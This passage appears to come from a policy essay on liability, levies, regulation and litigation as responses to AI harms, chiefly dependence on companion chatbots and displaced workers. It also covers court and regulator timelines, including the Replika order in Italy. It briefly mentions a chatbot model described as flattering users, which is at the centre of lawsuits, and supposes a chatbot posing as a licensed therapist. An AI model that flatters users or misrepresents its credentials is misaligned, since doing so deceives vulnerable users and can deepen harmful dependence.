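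A levy on developers would avoid most of these problems, because the government would not have to prove wrongdoing. In the worked case, the extra treatment costs $120 per user each year. If users spend two hours a day with their companions, a levy of about 16 cents an hour would cover it. Like the tobacco payments, the levy would rise with use, but it could also be lower for companions that proved less addictive. Officials would still have to estimate the harm before setting the levy.

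Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI risk. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that he expects AI harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems, which would make them easier to sue over. He said on the AXRP podcast that a tax may work better for pollution, where one person's driving does a little harm to many people. Most gradual AI harms resemble pollution more closely, so his reasoning favours a tax for them.

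A levy could also help displaced workers, who have nobody to sue. There is a US precedent in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 funded retraining and income support for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Workers did not have to show that anyone had wronged them. Congress let the programme start to wind down in 2022.

Several proposals would put money from AI companies into a fund. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes sending part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would receive nothing until someone won a suit. Trout suggests that the government could insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and spend the premiums on safety and managing disruption from AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work.

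However, they expect such a tax to be only a stopgap, because companies would look for ways around it and countries without it might grow faster. The tax could also worsen the problem it was meant to solve. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue and used the money to support its citizens would depend less on those citizens, who would depend more on it. American states that had borrowed against their tobacco payments faced a milder version of this conflict of interest when a verdict threatened Philip Morris.

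### The case against relying on liability

Critics worry that liability would discourage useful AI. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 that differing state rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will keep developing it even when they have to pay for the harm it does. This is persuasive for a company that earns most of the value it creates, but less so for the maker of a cheap tutoring app, which would pay for all the harm the app does while students received most of the benefit.

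Geistfeld adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make people pay twice for the same protection. If a user's health insurance already covers therapy and the developer must also insure against that cost, the developer will raise its price and the user will pay for both policies. That would be worthwhile only if the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. This objection is weaker for mental health care in the United States, where many people have poor coverage or none.

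Liability would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on a private computer. A lonely teenager could use a companion built by an anonymous hobbyist from a model that a Chinese company released for free. The hobbyist would be hard to find and would have little money, and American plaintiffs might struggle to collect from the Chinese company. If liability made the large American services more restrictive, some of their most dependent users might move to companions with no safeguards.

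Frazier also doubts that judges have the expertise to deal with AI. Weil answers that a court applying strict liability has to decide only whether the system caused the harm, not which safety measures the developer should have used. But deciding what caused a gradual harm takes statistical evidence like that in the worked case. Under Weil's plan, a jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. He told AXRP that juries could be quite inaccurate without spoiling the incentive, as long as they did not consistently guess too high or too low. That seems optimistic given how widely experts disagree on the subject.

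Many critics think regulation is the better tool. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024) disputes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe and that companies are better placed than officials to find out. His argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks but matters less for dependence, where a regulator could order age checks or time limits now without solving any deep technical problem.

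Liability and regulation can work together. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Weil himself wants any new AI regulation to say expressly that it does not block tort claims.

### Can the law move faster?

The states' case against Meta was unusually quick, but it still took 34 months from filing to settlement. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the flattering model at the centre of many chatbot suits, in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later. If a state had sued on the day of the release and the case had moved as fast as the one against Meta, it would have settled 13 months after the model was retired. A settlement can still be useful if its terms, such as a limit on teenagers' daily use, apply to the company's later products rather than only to GPT-4o.

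Courts can act sooner, sometimes within weeks, by issuing a preliminary injunction, which requires a company to do or stop doing something while the case continues. In federal court, the plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A state could meet this test if a chatbot were posing as a licensed therapist. The test would be much harder to meet for a harm that develops over years, because the early evidence is weak and waiting a few months may not seem likely to cause irreparable harm.

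Regulators with emergency powers can be faster still. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children. It could do this without a trial, and it did not impose its €5 million fine until 2025. Around the time of the order, Replika also stopped its companions from having erotic conversations, and many users described the change as losing a partner. A sudden order can hurt the people it is meant to protect, so a court might do better to phase in limits for existing users.

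State attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they sue. This can reveal internal research early, and companies sometimes change a product while an investigation is under way. But investigations can be slow too. A group of states announced one into Instagram in November 2021 and sued almost two years later.

Disclosure orders could do the most to fill the gaps in evidence about gradual harms. In November 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A similar sample from a companion app could show how often users become dependent and whether the company's changes make dependence more or less common. But the order came nearly two years into the case, and OpenAI fought it on privacy grounds. Anonymized conversations also cannot be matched to health records, so they would not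 show how many users became ill.
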